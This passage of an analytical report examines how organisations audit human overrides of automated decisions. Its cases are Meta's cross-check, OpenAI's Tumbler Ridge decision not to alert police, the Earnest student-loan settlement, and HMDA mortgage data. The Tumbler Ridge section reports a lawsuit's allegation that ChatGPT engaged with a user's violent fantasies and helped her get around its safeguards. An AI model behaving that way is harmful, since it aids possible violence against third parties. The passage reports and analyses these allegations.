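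It is unclear whether language models now do any of the cross-check reviews. If people still do them, a place on the list has become more valuable, because other users are less likely to reach a person. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users who lose their accounts by mistake often find that AI handles the appeal too.

Meta still makes mistakes with prominent accounts. On October 17, 2026, it suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta later said its automated protections had suspended the account by mistake. Since Meta doesn't confirm who is on its lists, outsiders can't tell whether cross-check failed to protect the account or never covered it.

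In Brazil, both campaigns in that month's presidential runoff accused Meta of unfair treatment. Wallace reports that Meta told the electoral court a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. As with cross-check, selected accounts get extra human review, but here the restriction applies while the account waits. A slow reviewer would therefore harm the campaign instead of the people who see its advertisements, and an auditor would need to compare the two campaigns' waiting times.

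## OpenAI and Tumbler Ridge: a decision not to alert the police

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian ChatGPT user over conversations about violence and decided not to tell the police. On February 10, 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then herself. Unlike Meta's cross-check reviewers, who decide what stays up on Meta's own platforms, OpenAI's staff had to decide whether to escalate a case to an outside authority. Failing to report a real threat can lead to deaths, and reporting a false one can send officers to the home of someone who was never going to hurt anyone. The public knows about this decision only because of the killings that followed, which makes it hard to judge fairly.

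### The company's account

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence 16 days after the killings. An automated system detected the account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI decided that she had broken the policy, and it closed the account. On the police referral, O'Leary wrote that, based on what the company could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

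OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it missed her second account. The company found that account only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police. O'Leary did not mention any disagreement among staff or say who made the final decision.

### What reporters and plaintiffs add

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real violence and urged leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

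This is compatible with O'Leary's letter, but it suggests that an audit should also examine decisions made above the reviewers. If the Journal is right, the software flagged the account, some of the staff who debated it wanted to refer it to the police, and more senior people overruled them. An audit that compared only the software's flags with the reviewers' decisions would miss the overruling.

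British Columbia makes a stronger claim in a lawsuit it filed in September 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the company's leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The complaint names the chief executive, Sam Altman, among those who overruled staff. Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) points out that for this the complaint relies on the whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, so it doesn't independently confirm the newspaper's report. In December, EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) described a complaint alleging that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

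Leaders need a good reason to reject a unanimous recommendation from their review team, but settling a split among staff is an ordinary part of their job. A log of each person's recommendation would show whether the whole team recommended a referral or only "some employees" wanted one.

### How the threshold changed

A spokeswoman told the Journal that a referral in June 2025 required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary wrote of credible and imminent "planning". "Risk" and "planning" could lead to different decisions, since someone who describes shootings for days without choosing a place or a date may be a risk but hasn't shown much planning. Which wording the reviewers applied isn't public.

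OpenAI has since loosened the criteria. It still requires an imminent and credible risk, but reviewers can now find one even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it to the police under these criteria.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current process. Software flags an account or conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or send the case for closer review. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. The company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk. It does not explain who makes the final decision or what happens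 when reviewers disagree.

O'Leary's statement about what OpenAI would do today is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone can write a rule that catches a case they already know about. It would be stronger if OpenAI also said how many other accounts from 2025 it would refer to the police under the new criteria. Referring 40 more would be a modest correction, but the police could not properly investigate 40,000.

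O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", so the looser version may have been in force before February 10. In that case, OpenAI already had a closed file that met its current standard. O'Leary did not say whether anyone had reviewed old cases. A company that loosens a threshold like this one should recheck recent cases that fell just short of the old one.

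The new criteria also give reviewers more discretion. Two people can usually agree on whether a user has named a target, but they are less likely to agree on whether violence may be imminent when the user has named no target, weapon or date. Reviewers might also see danger more readily in some groups of users than in others. An auditor could check for this by comparing the groups' referral rates among users rated equally risky under the structured criteria.

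### Lawsuits and inquiries up to December 2026

Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in a California federal court in April 2026. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that another 30 followed on September 2, from plaintiffs who include school staff and students. British Columbia and the local school board sued on September 21. Their case builds on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California ruling about a psychotherapist's duty to warn. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that no court has applied that duty to an AI company.

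OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. On December 7 it also argued that it had no duty to alert the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It told the court that it was not in the position of a therapist whose patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person". OpenAI's policy now goes further than the therapist's duty, since its reviewers can refer a user to the police even if the user has named no target.

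The conversations are starting to become public. OpenAI had refused to give them to the province, but shortly before the December motion a judge ruled that the company could not seal the logs entirely and could make only narrow redactions. The plaintiffs allege in a new filing that ChatGPT engaged with the user's violent fantasies and helped her get around its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit details ChatGPT conversations before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused her requests over 1,800 times and suggested professional help over 500 times.

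Those totals measure how the chatbot behaved. To judge the June 2025 decision, an auditor would need to know how many of the refusals came before it, because she was still using ChatGPT after OpenAI updated it that fall. A separate question is why a long run of later refusals on the second account didn't lead to another review.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for its policies and for details of the attacker's interactions with its applications, but the company did not comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the information, an order OpenAI is now challenging in court (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said in September that Parliament would address AI safety (CityNews, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety,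 Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

OpenAI announced further changes on October 30. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and the company may pause the account if this keeps happening. OpenAI also said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and promised a safety report every six months from early 2027.

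### One known failure and no error rate

Tumbler Ridge shows that OpenAI's process can fail, but not how often it does. If staff had considered 20 accounts like this one in 2025 and referred none, a mass killing by one of those users would suggest that the threshold was far too high. If they had considered 20,000, even a careful team with a sensible threshold might have missed one. OpenAI has not said which number is closer to the truth.

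Only one failure is known, but there may be others. OpenAI found the second account because the attacker's name was in the news. If a man injures his partner, nobody is likely to search for his old ChatGPT account, even if reviewers once read his messages and decided not to alert the police.

Hindsight also makes the decision hard to audit. Anyone who knows what happened in February will read the messages from June as a warning, and may read them alongside facts that came out later, such as a game the attacker had made on Roblox that simulated a mass shooting. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's reviewers knew about the game. An auditor should therefore judge the decision using only what was in the file on the day it was made.

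A blind re-review could reduce the effect of hindsight. The auditor would mix this file with, say, 200 others that OpenAI escalated internally at around the same time, remove names and outcomes, and ask outside specialists which ones they would refer under the 2025 threshold. If nearly all of them picked this file and few of the others, the decision was probably a mistake by the standards of the time. If they also picked half of the others, this file did not stand out, and the problem lay in the threshold or in how staff applied it generally. Some specialists might recognise the case from the news, so the auditor would have to ask about that and exclude the answers of those who did.

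Outcomes are also hard to use. When OpenAI bans someone without referring them to the police, it usually learns nothing more about them, which is a version of the selective labels problem. A referral can change the predicted outcome. If officers visit a user and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or the user might not have attacked anyway.

### Figures that would permit a judgment

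| Figure | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Accounts flagged for possible violence, plus a checked sample of accounts not flagged | How much the software misses |
| Accounts that a person reviewed, with the time taken and the result | Whether reviewers can read conversations properly |
| Referrals, by country, agency and type of threat | Whether staff apply the threshold consistently |
| Cases where any reviewer wanted a referral and the company declined, with the decision-maker and reason | How often leaders overrule staff, and on what grounds |
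| Later outcomes, including charges, unfounded reports and known violence by users not referred | Whether the threshold is in roughly the right place |

OpenAI's April and October posts give a number for only one of these, referrals. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, so outsiders can't tell whether the looser criteria led to more referrals. The company also didn't say which countries received the referrals or how many led to arrests or charges. The promised report will contain "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to any particular measurement.

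Recording disagreements would take little effort. In June 2025 about a dozen people had a view on one case, and each could have entered a recommendation and a reason code before the discussion began. The order matters because people may change their minds, or keep quiet, once they know what their managers think.

Later outcomes are harder to collect without tracking people. OpenAI could, however, repeat more widely what it did after Tumbler Ridge, by comparing the names of people charged with serious attacks with those on accounts it had flagged or banned. This would miss anyone who had used a false name, but it would give a minimum count of failures without monitoring users who had done nothing. OpenAI could also ask the police what they found in the cases it referred to them. Canadian police could reply through the direct points of contact that OpenAI has already promised.

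### A lower threshold and its costs

People who want more referrals can argue that an unnecessary police visit does far less harm than a missed attack. They can also point out that the police may know things the company doesn't. The Journal reports that officers had been to the attacker's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. Her conversations with ChatGPT might have looked more serious to someone who knew that.

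British Columbia claims in its complaint that "one telephone call" could have prevented the killings. That's possible, since the police would have had about eight months to act. But they already had reasons to worry about the attacker, and nobody can know what they would have done after a call from OpenAI.

The main difficulty with a lower threshold is that very few people who write about violence go on to commit it. Suppose reviewers read 20,000 flagged accounts in a year, and 20 of the account holders will attack someone unless the police step in. The figures below are invented, but any rare event produces a similar pattern.

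| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred | 100 | 2,000 |
| Future attackers referred | 5 | 15 |
| Future attackers missed | 15 | 5 |
| Referred users who would have attacked nobody | 95 | 1,985 |

With the loose threshold, the police learn of ten more future attackers and 1,890 more people who would have attacked nobody, or 189 for each extra attacker. Many people would accept that if a referral led to a short, polite conversation. It becomes harder to defend if officers arrive armed, or if they get so many referrals that they stop taking them seriously.

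A referral can also have much more serious consequences than a conversation. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom police arrested after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. The police accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI linked to a report of this case as an example of how referrals help disrupt violent plots. It may well be one, but an arrest doesn't establish that. Investigators should see both sides of a conversation before they judge what a user meant.

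Users lose some privacy even when nobody calls the police, because someone has to read their conversations to decide whether to call. Two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. People frightened by their own violent thoughts might also stop telling ChatGPT about them if they expect a police visit, and ChatGPT could then no longer suggest that they get help.

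OpenAI could get some of the benefit of a lower referral threshold without lowering it for everyone. When a trained reviewer recommends a referral and a manager disagrees, the company could require a quick opinion from an independent threat-assessment specialist. If the Journal's account is right, this rule would have applied in June 2025. The added work would depend on how often staff and managers disagree, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

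## Earnest: loan underwriters who could overrule the model

Underwriters at Earnest, a US student lender, allegedly overruled the company's model without asking anyone senior, although they were supposed to under the company's rules. In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims about both its models and its underwriters. The allegations appear in the settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denied them and settled before any court examined them.

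### From knockout rules to a price

Earnest began with personal loans in 2014, added student loan refinancing in 2015 and started making new student loans in 2019. According to the attorney general, an application generally went through three stages:

1. The "prescreen decline" stage applied knockout rules, fixed criteria that reject an applicant automatically. Until June 2023 one of these rules rejected non-citizens without a green card before they could submit a full application.
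2. The "quick decline" or "quick score" stage applied further knockout rules.
3. The "risk score" stage completed the scoring.

The resulting score recommended whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

Staff had shaped this score before any underwriter saw it. The refinancing model began as a scorecard, and staff chose the variables and weights they thought would predict default. Until September 2017, one variable was the average default rate at the applicant's college or university. The attorney general alleges that this variable was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms. Testing the model's outputs by race might have revealed this, but Earnest allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact.

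### Exceptions without a policy or a record

Earnest's written policies required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. The attorney general alleges that in practice, until 2018, underwriters could override the model on both approval and price. Earnest had no written policy on how to decide exceptions and no practice of recording them.

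Underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider, but no guidance on how to weigh them against each other. They also assumed that certain careers, degrees and jobs predicted a high income. For example, an underwriter could give a discount to someone at a top law firm even if the rate based on the score was higher. The assumption may have been sound, since a new lawyer can have both large debts and good prospects. To check it, Earnest would have needed to know who had received a discount for this reason and how well they repaid.

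An audit of approval rates would miss price overrides because the loan counts as an approval either way. Suppose two people each borrow $60,000 over ten years, and the model recommends 7% for both. If an underwriter gives one of them 6%, that borrower pays about $3,700 less in total than the other.

An adjustment for a single factor could decide whether an applicant near the approval threshold got a loan. The attorney general alleges that some applicants with similar finances received different outcomes. Staff had apparently noticed the problem, since they discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages and worried that colleagues were misapplying the adjustments.

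The settlement gives neither the number of overrides nor their distribution by race. The state alleged that the underwriters' discretion was arbitrary but gave no evidence that it favoured one group, so its factual claim about them was weaker than its claim about the college default rate. It could still argue that Earnest's practices were unfair or deceptive under Massachusetts consumer protection law, and it counted the missing policy and records among those practices. A lender that keeps no record of its overrides may make discrimination harder to prove, but the missing records can become part of the case against it. For US mortgages, researchers can compare the software's recommendation with the lender's decision, which nobody could do reliably with the records Earnest allegedly kept.

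### False reasons from a drop-down menu

US credit law requires a lender to tell a rejected applicant the specific reasons. When Earnest's employees declined someone manually, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. The attorney general alleges that various versions of the menu lacked some of the educational variables the models used, such as school rank and degree type. If the true reason was missing, the employee picked another, and the applicant could receive a false explanation.

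A false explanation can lead someone to fix the wrong thing. Suppose a lender refuses a nurse a loan because of her college's default rate, but the refusal letter gives her income as the reason. She might wait a year for a pay rise and apply again, and her college would still count against her. She would also have no reason to question whether a lender should judge her by other students' defaults.

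Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons for declining applications, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the scoring model had declined the application, without being able to see how that model had reached its result. The employee's explanation is a guess, but in the database it looks the same as a reason that someone knew to be true.

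These errors also mislead auditors. If 300 of 1,000 refusals carry the code for low income, an auditor may conclude that income is the main obstacle, even though staff chose that code in 150 of those cases because nothing on the menu fitted. Adding "other" to the menu would help only if employees had to explain their choice and someone read the explanations. Whoever adds a variable to the model should also check that the menu includes a matching reason.

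Even an accurate menu of this kind would have missed much of the discretion at Earnest, because it recorded only why staff refused people. Staff do not need to send a refusal letter when they give a lawyer a discount or approve an applicant below the threshold. In the invented lender example, where the final impact ratio was 0.76, 750 of the 1,150 overrides were approvals below the threshold. A lender therefore needs a reason code for every override, including those that favour the applicant.

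### A new model built to copy old decisions

Underwriters' discretion can also influence a later model. The attorney general alleges that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, "in part or in whole", to replicate the company's past decisions on refinancing applications. Earnest launched the new loans in 2019, after the period in which underwriters could allegedly override the refinancing model freely. If the new model was designed this way, it may have reproduced some of those underwriters' habits.

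The state's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), describes the models as trained on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". The settlement alleges that people chose variables for the refinancing model without firm procedures for checking that the variables predicted repayment, and that for the later model the company copied the outcomes of earlier applications. Removing a bad variable would address the first problem but might not solve the second, because a model can learn to reproduce the old decisions from other variables.

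Suppose a lender's underwriters usually approved lawyers just below the threshold and refused nurses with the same score. The lender trains a new model to predict those decisions and tests it on old files held back from training. The model matches the underwriters 95% of the time. That accuracy shows only how well the model copies the underwriters, not whether the lawyers were more likely to repay.

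The lender may then see its overrides fall from 200 per 1,000 applications to 20, because the new model already recommends what the underwriters would have done. A manager could mistake this for a reduction in discretion. An auditor who compared the new model's recommendations with the final decisions would find little disagreement, so the comparison that exposed the invented lender would no longer work. The auditor would need to know what the training labels were and who decided them.

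Training on repayment instead would remove the direct copying but run into the selective labels problem. If the lender kept the old model's recommendation next to each human decision, it could at least find the cases where an underwriter had changed the result and test how much the new model depends on them.

### What Earnest must do about models and people

The settlement bans Earnest from using school rank or college default rates in its models, and from automatically rejecting non-citizens without a green card. It also sets duties for "judgmental underwriting", in which a person uses discretion to assess whether an applicant is creditworthy. These duties are much less detailed than those for models.

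| | Models | Human underwriters |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-lending checks | Annual tests, with more after events such as a model update or a credible staff complaint | Annual monitoring of decisions and policies, with no method specified |
| Inventory | Algorithms, training data, parameters, dates of use and test results | None |
| Record of each case | Inputs, prediction, how Earnest used it, decision, price and any later default | "Documented", with no list of contents |
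| Time Earnest must keep case records | Four years | At least four years |
| Responsibility | An oversight team with a named chair | No team or person specified |
| Other duties | A way for staff to report algorithmic bias safely | Legal training, and controls to keep overrides of scores and prices lawful |

The settlement requires eleven items in total in the inventory and case record for models. Earnest must also document every judgmental decision people make, but a note saying "approved after review" might be enough. The settlement doesn't explicitly require the underwriter's name, the reason for the override or the name of anyone who approved it. It also doesn't require Earnest to compare overrides between groups, although annual monitoring would be hard to do well without that comparison.

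The model records partly fill this gap. They include the prediction, the decision and the price, so an auditor can use them to find overrides. But they won't necessarily show whether one underwriter made most of the overrides, or whether the lawyer's discount was for a job offer or a friendship.

The definition of judgmental underwriting also leaves out people who only verify income, validate documents or look for fraud. Those employees can still affect who gets a loan. If an employee accepts one payslip from some applicants but asks others for three, the second group may give up before an underwriter sees their files.

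Earnest had 180 days to review its compliance, then 90 days to correct any problems and 60 more to report to the attorney general. It must then report annually for three years and supply raw data on Massachusetts customers when asked. The settlement doesn't require the state to publish the reports, so outsiders may never learn what the monitoring of underwriters found.

Lenders who read about the case second-hand could miss the settlement's requirements for human underwriters. *No AI Law?* (Metrey, 2025), a summary for the law firm Hudson Cook, recommends the settlement's framework to other companies. Its list of the framework's key elements includes model inventories, annual testing and better refusal notices, but leaves out the training, monitoring and override controls for underwriters.

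### How bank examiners check overrides

US bank supervisors had more specific checks long before the settlement. *Fair Lending* (2023), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gives examiners a procedure for overrides. It is based on procedures that several agencies adopted in 2009. Examiners ask who may override the score, on what criteria and how the bank documents each override. They also ask for the number of high-side and low-side overrides of each type. For prices, a high-side override charges more than the bank's policy indicates, and a low-side override charges less.

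The OCC's warning signs include excessive overrides, frequent use of "other" as the reason for an override, and several override criteria with no guidance on which matters most. Earnest's alleged five-page list closely resembles the last of these.

Examiners first consider whether a preliminary statistical analysis can show if the bank used overrides at similar rates for each group. They can then compare individual files. Suppose the cutoff is 620 and a bank approved a white applicant with a score of 600 because she had a signed job offer. The examiner looks for Black applicants who scored between 600 and 619, also had a job offer, and were refused. If there are any, the bank has to explain the difference. For high-side overrides, the examiner starts with a Black applicant who passed the cutoff but was refused, and looks for white applicants whom the bank approved despite the same problem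 and an equal or lower score.

This method can uncover unequal treatment even at a small bank, where a statistical test would have too few cases. But it depends on underwriters recording an accurate reason for each override. If they recorded no reason, or picked a false one from a menu, the examiner would not know which applicants to compare.

OCC examiners also review what staff do before an application is scored, which the Earnest settlement largely leaves out. They compare 50 refused applicants from a protected group who scored just below the cutoff with 50 approved applicants from the comparison group who scored just above it. They check whether staff described the two groups' qualifications in the same way and gave both the same help improving their applications.

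Guidance on *model risk*, the danger of losses from wrong or misused models, gave banks a different reason to track overrides. The OCC (1997) told banks to review how overrides performed and listed "excessive overrides" among the problems its examiners had seen. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) added that banks should document overrides and evaluate the reasons for them. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, probably meant the model needed revising.

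A high override rate can point to a poor model or to undisciplined underwriters. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* says it may also mean that the scoring system doesn't match the lender's policies, and adds that overrides can widen access to credit. Repayment records can help distinguish these explanations. If lawyers with a discount default no more often than other borrowers at the lower rate, the model probably overestimated their risk. The lender would still have to check whether nurses with equally good prospects got the same discount.

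### The guidance in 2026

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) does not mention overrides, so the specific advice to track them is gone, though a bank might still do so as part of the general monitoring the guidance recommends. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for failing to follow it. The OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance at the same time, as announced in its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

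The fair-lending procedure appears to remain in place. In July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop examining banks for disparate impact and removed the subject from its handbook, according to its *Fair Lending* (2025). But examiners still look for *disparate treatment*, which means treating similar applicants differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Comparing override files tests for this. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists no withdrawal of the handbook up to December 2. It is unclear how often examiners use the procedure. An internal email deferred all fair-lending examinations until the end of January 2026, according to Cooley's *OCC to Halt Fair Lending Exams*, which cites Bloomberg Law.

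The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also changed its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. Since July 21, 2026, the bureau has held that the act does not authorise disparate-impact liability (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). Such liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws (Mondaq, *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the change in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

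The change would make parts of the Earnest case harder to bring today. Massachusetts based its claim about college default rates on disparate impact under the federal act, but it based its claim about the underwriters directly on state consumer protection law, which the federal rule does not change. Earnest's obligations also continue, and its annual reports to Massachusetts are due until about 2029.

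## US mortgage data: comparing the software's recommendation with the lender's decision

Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), US mortgage lenders tell regulators about each application, including the applicant's race and income and whether they approved the loan. Since 2018, they have also had to report the recommendation of their underwriting software, if they used any. For millions of applications a year, a regulator can therefore see whether the lender overrode the software, in which direction and for whom, information that Earnest allegedly never recorded.

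### What the software recommends, and who can see it

Three systems handle most applications. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-controlled companies that buy mortgages from lenders, each own one. The third belongs to the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures loans to people with small down payments. The software predicts the risk of default from facts such as credit history, debts and savings, and checks whether the loan meets the programme's rules. It can't use the applicant's race or neighbourhood.

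The recommendation doesn't bind the lender. An underwriter may refuse a loan that the software accepted if the applicant's income can't be verified or the house turns out to be worth less than expected. The underwriter may also approve a loan that the software rejected if the applicant has a good explanation for an old missed payment.

The public version of the data shows the applicant's race and income, the area and the lender's decision, but not the credit score or the software's recommendation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed withholding both, along with exact dates, property addresses and the loan officer's identifier, according to Banking Exchange's *CFPB gives some mortgage lenders reporting choice*. An outsider can find, for example, that a lender refuses Black applicants twice as often as white ones, but can't tell how much of the difference comes from the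 software rather than the underwriters. Even regulators don't learn from these reports which underwriter made the decision. Lenders that made fewer than 500 mortgages in each of the previous two years don't have to report the new fields.

### Nine million applications

In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Federal Reserve economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used the confidential reports for 2018 and 2019. They began with almost 15 million applications to buy or refinance a home and kept the 8,975,213 that were for ordinary 30-year fixed-rate loans and had gone through one of the three systems. They excluded applications that people had withdrawn or never completed.

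| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender refused | 8% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Software did not recommend approval | 5% | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| Lender and software disagreed | 8% | 15% | 10% | 8% |

Lenders refused Black applicants more than twice as often as white applicants, but their decisions would still pass the four-fifths test. They approved 82% of Black applicants and 92% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.89. The ratio for the software's recommendations alone is 0.91. Because the ratio compares approval rates, even a large relative difference in refusal rates barely lowers it when lenders approve nearly everyone.

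Bhutta and colleagues then compared increasingly similar applicants using regression, a statistical method that estimates the gap between groups while holding other factors constant. They first compared people who had received the same recommendation from the software for the same type of loan. Next they also held constant credit score, income, the share of income spent on debt payments, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, county, month, lender and other factors.

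| Gap in refusal rates with white applicants, in percentage points | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Same software recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Same recommendation, similar finances, same lender | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The software's recommendation accounts for about half of the gap for Black applicants and a third of the gap for Hispanic applicants. Accounting for it widens the gap for Asian applicants, because the software recommended them slightly more often than white applicants but lenders refused them more often. "Excess denials" is the study's term for the last row. The published version, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), reports the same range of 1 to 2 points. In the early 1990s, Munnell and colleagues found about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Two points is much less than that, but it still amounts to about 13,500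 refusals among the 676,000 Black applicants in the sample.

The excess appears in both directions of override. Lenders refused about 7% of the applications the software had accepted (roughly 580,000 high-side overrides) and approved about 40% of those it had not (roughly 230,000 low-side overrides). The invented lender, by contrast, made more low-side overrides than high-side ones. When the software had accepted two similar applicants, lenders were 1.8 percentage points more likely to refuse the Black applicant than the white one. When it had rejected both, the gap was 3.0 points. The corresponding gaps were 0.8 and 2.0 points for Hispanic applicants, and 1.3 and 2.8 points for Asian applicants.

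### Why 1 to 2 points may be too high

The remaining gap could be an upper or a lower bound on bias, depending on what counts as bias. Bhutta and colleagues were looking for disparate treatment, and they think their estimate overstates it because underwriters see information that the data omit, such as an applicant's savings and time in the current job.

The software's recommendations provide a check on this because the software can't use race. After the same adjustments, it still rejects Black applicants 1.5 percentage points more often, so the difference must come from information available to the software but not to the researchers. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, the gap is close to zero. Any innocent explanation of their excess denials must therefore involve something beyond the software's recommendation, such as stricter lending standards or documents that are hard to verify.

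The study's other main evidence comes from the 100 largest lenders. Lenders often add their own requirements to the software's, and Bhutta and colleagues measured each lender's strictness by how often it refused white applicants with comparable finances. Stricter lenders had more excess denials of minority applicants. For Black applicants, the excess was 0.7 percentage points at the least strict third of lenders and 3.8 at the strictest third. This would happen if strict lenders required, say, six months of savings from everyone and Black applicants were less likely to have that much. Strict lenders' borrowers also fell behind on payments less often, which suggests that at least some of the extra requirements reduced risk.

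The link with strictness has another possible explanation. A lender that often refuses people whom the software accepts may be leaving more to its underwriters' judgment, and biased underwriters can do more harm where they have more to decide. The HMDA reports don't show whether an underwriter applied a fixed rule or made a judgment. However, at online lenders that automate more of the process, excess denials of Black applicants were about 2 points higher than elsewhere, which counts against this explanation because they should have been lower if biased human judgment were the cause.

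For a supervisor, the results for individual lenders may be more useful than the national average. At least 85 of the 100 lenders had some excess denials for each minority group, and at least ten had an excess of 4 points or more. Chance will have inflated some of the highest estimates, but a supervisor could sensibly start by reading those lenders' files.

### Why the same figure may be too low

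The adjustments treat an applicant's recorded finances as accurate and fair. Suppose a loan officer helps white applicants document every source of income but does less for Black applicants. The Black applicants' debts will look larger relative to their income, and the regression will treat the resulting refusals as justified. Bhutta and colleagues looked for this in a survey and found that minority borrowers were no more likely than white ones to report a higher income than the lender had recorded. But the survey covered only people who had obtained a mortgage, so it missed anyone who was refused one because the lender had recorded too little of their income.

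Lenders may also discourage people from applying. The researchers compared the number of credit checks by mortgage lenders with the number of applications and found no consistent sign that lenders discouraged minorities more than others. This comparison has a similar weakness, because the credit data covered only people who already had a mortgage.

The reasons lenders gave for refusals are more worrying. Lenders attributed much of the excess in refusals to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. That could mean the documents were missing, or that staff gave some applicants less help in finding them. In the same survey, Black borrowers were nearly 10 points more likely than similar white borrowers to say that processing delays had forced them to redo paperwork. Lenders also cited credit history and debt for a sizable part of the excess among Black applicants, although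 the study had already adjusted for credit scores and debt ratios. This may have an innocent explanation, since a score doesn't capture everything in a credit history, but Bhutta and colleagues say such cases may deserve closer regulatory scrutiny.

Comparing people with the same recommendation also leaves any unfairness in the recommendation out of the estimate. Such unfairness can come from the software's inputs. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) examines whether credit scores contribute to unequal access to mortgages. A score for someone who has borrowed little is based on few facts and can easily be wrong, so a reliable borrower may look risky. In 2018 and 2019, Fannie Mae's software also ignored on-time rent payments, though counting them would have helped some people with little other credit history. And if an employer's discrimination caused someone to miss payments,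 the missed payments count against that person even though race is not an input.

Other researchers have estimated more disparate treatment. Bhutta and colleagues cite a study in which Giacoletti and colleagues found a 7-point gap between Black and white applicants and attributed at least half of it to disparate treatment. That study relied on how the timing of loans within a month differed by race, rather than adjusting for credit scores.

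The figure of 1 to 2 percentage points probably overstates how often lenders refused minority applicants whose complete files were as good as those of white applicants they approved. Overall unfairness in mortgage lending could still be greater, because the figure leaves out bias in the inputs and in the help that applicants receive.

### When lenders' discretion improves on a model

The mortgage data show who benefits from overrides, but not whether overrides lead to better lending. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested the second question with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. Credit2B, a credit-information firm, used a neural network to score each customer and recommend a credit limit.

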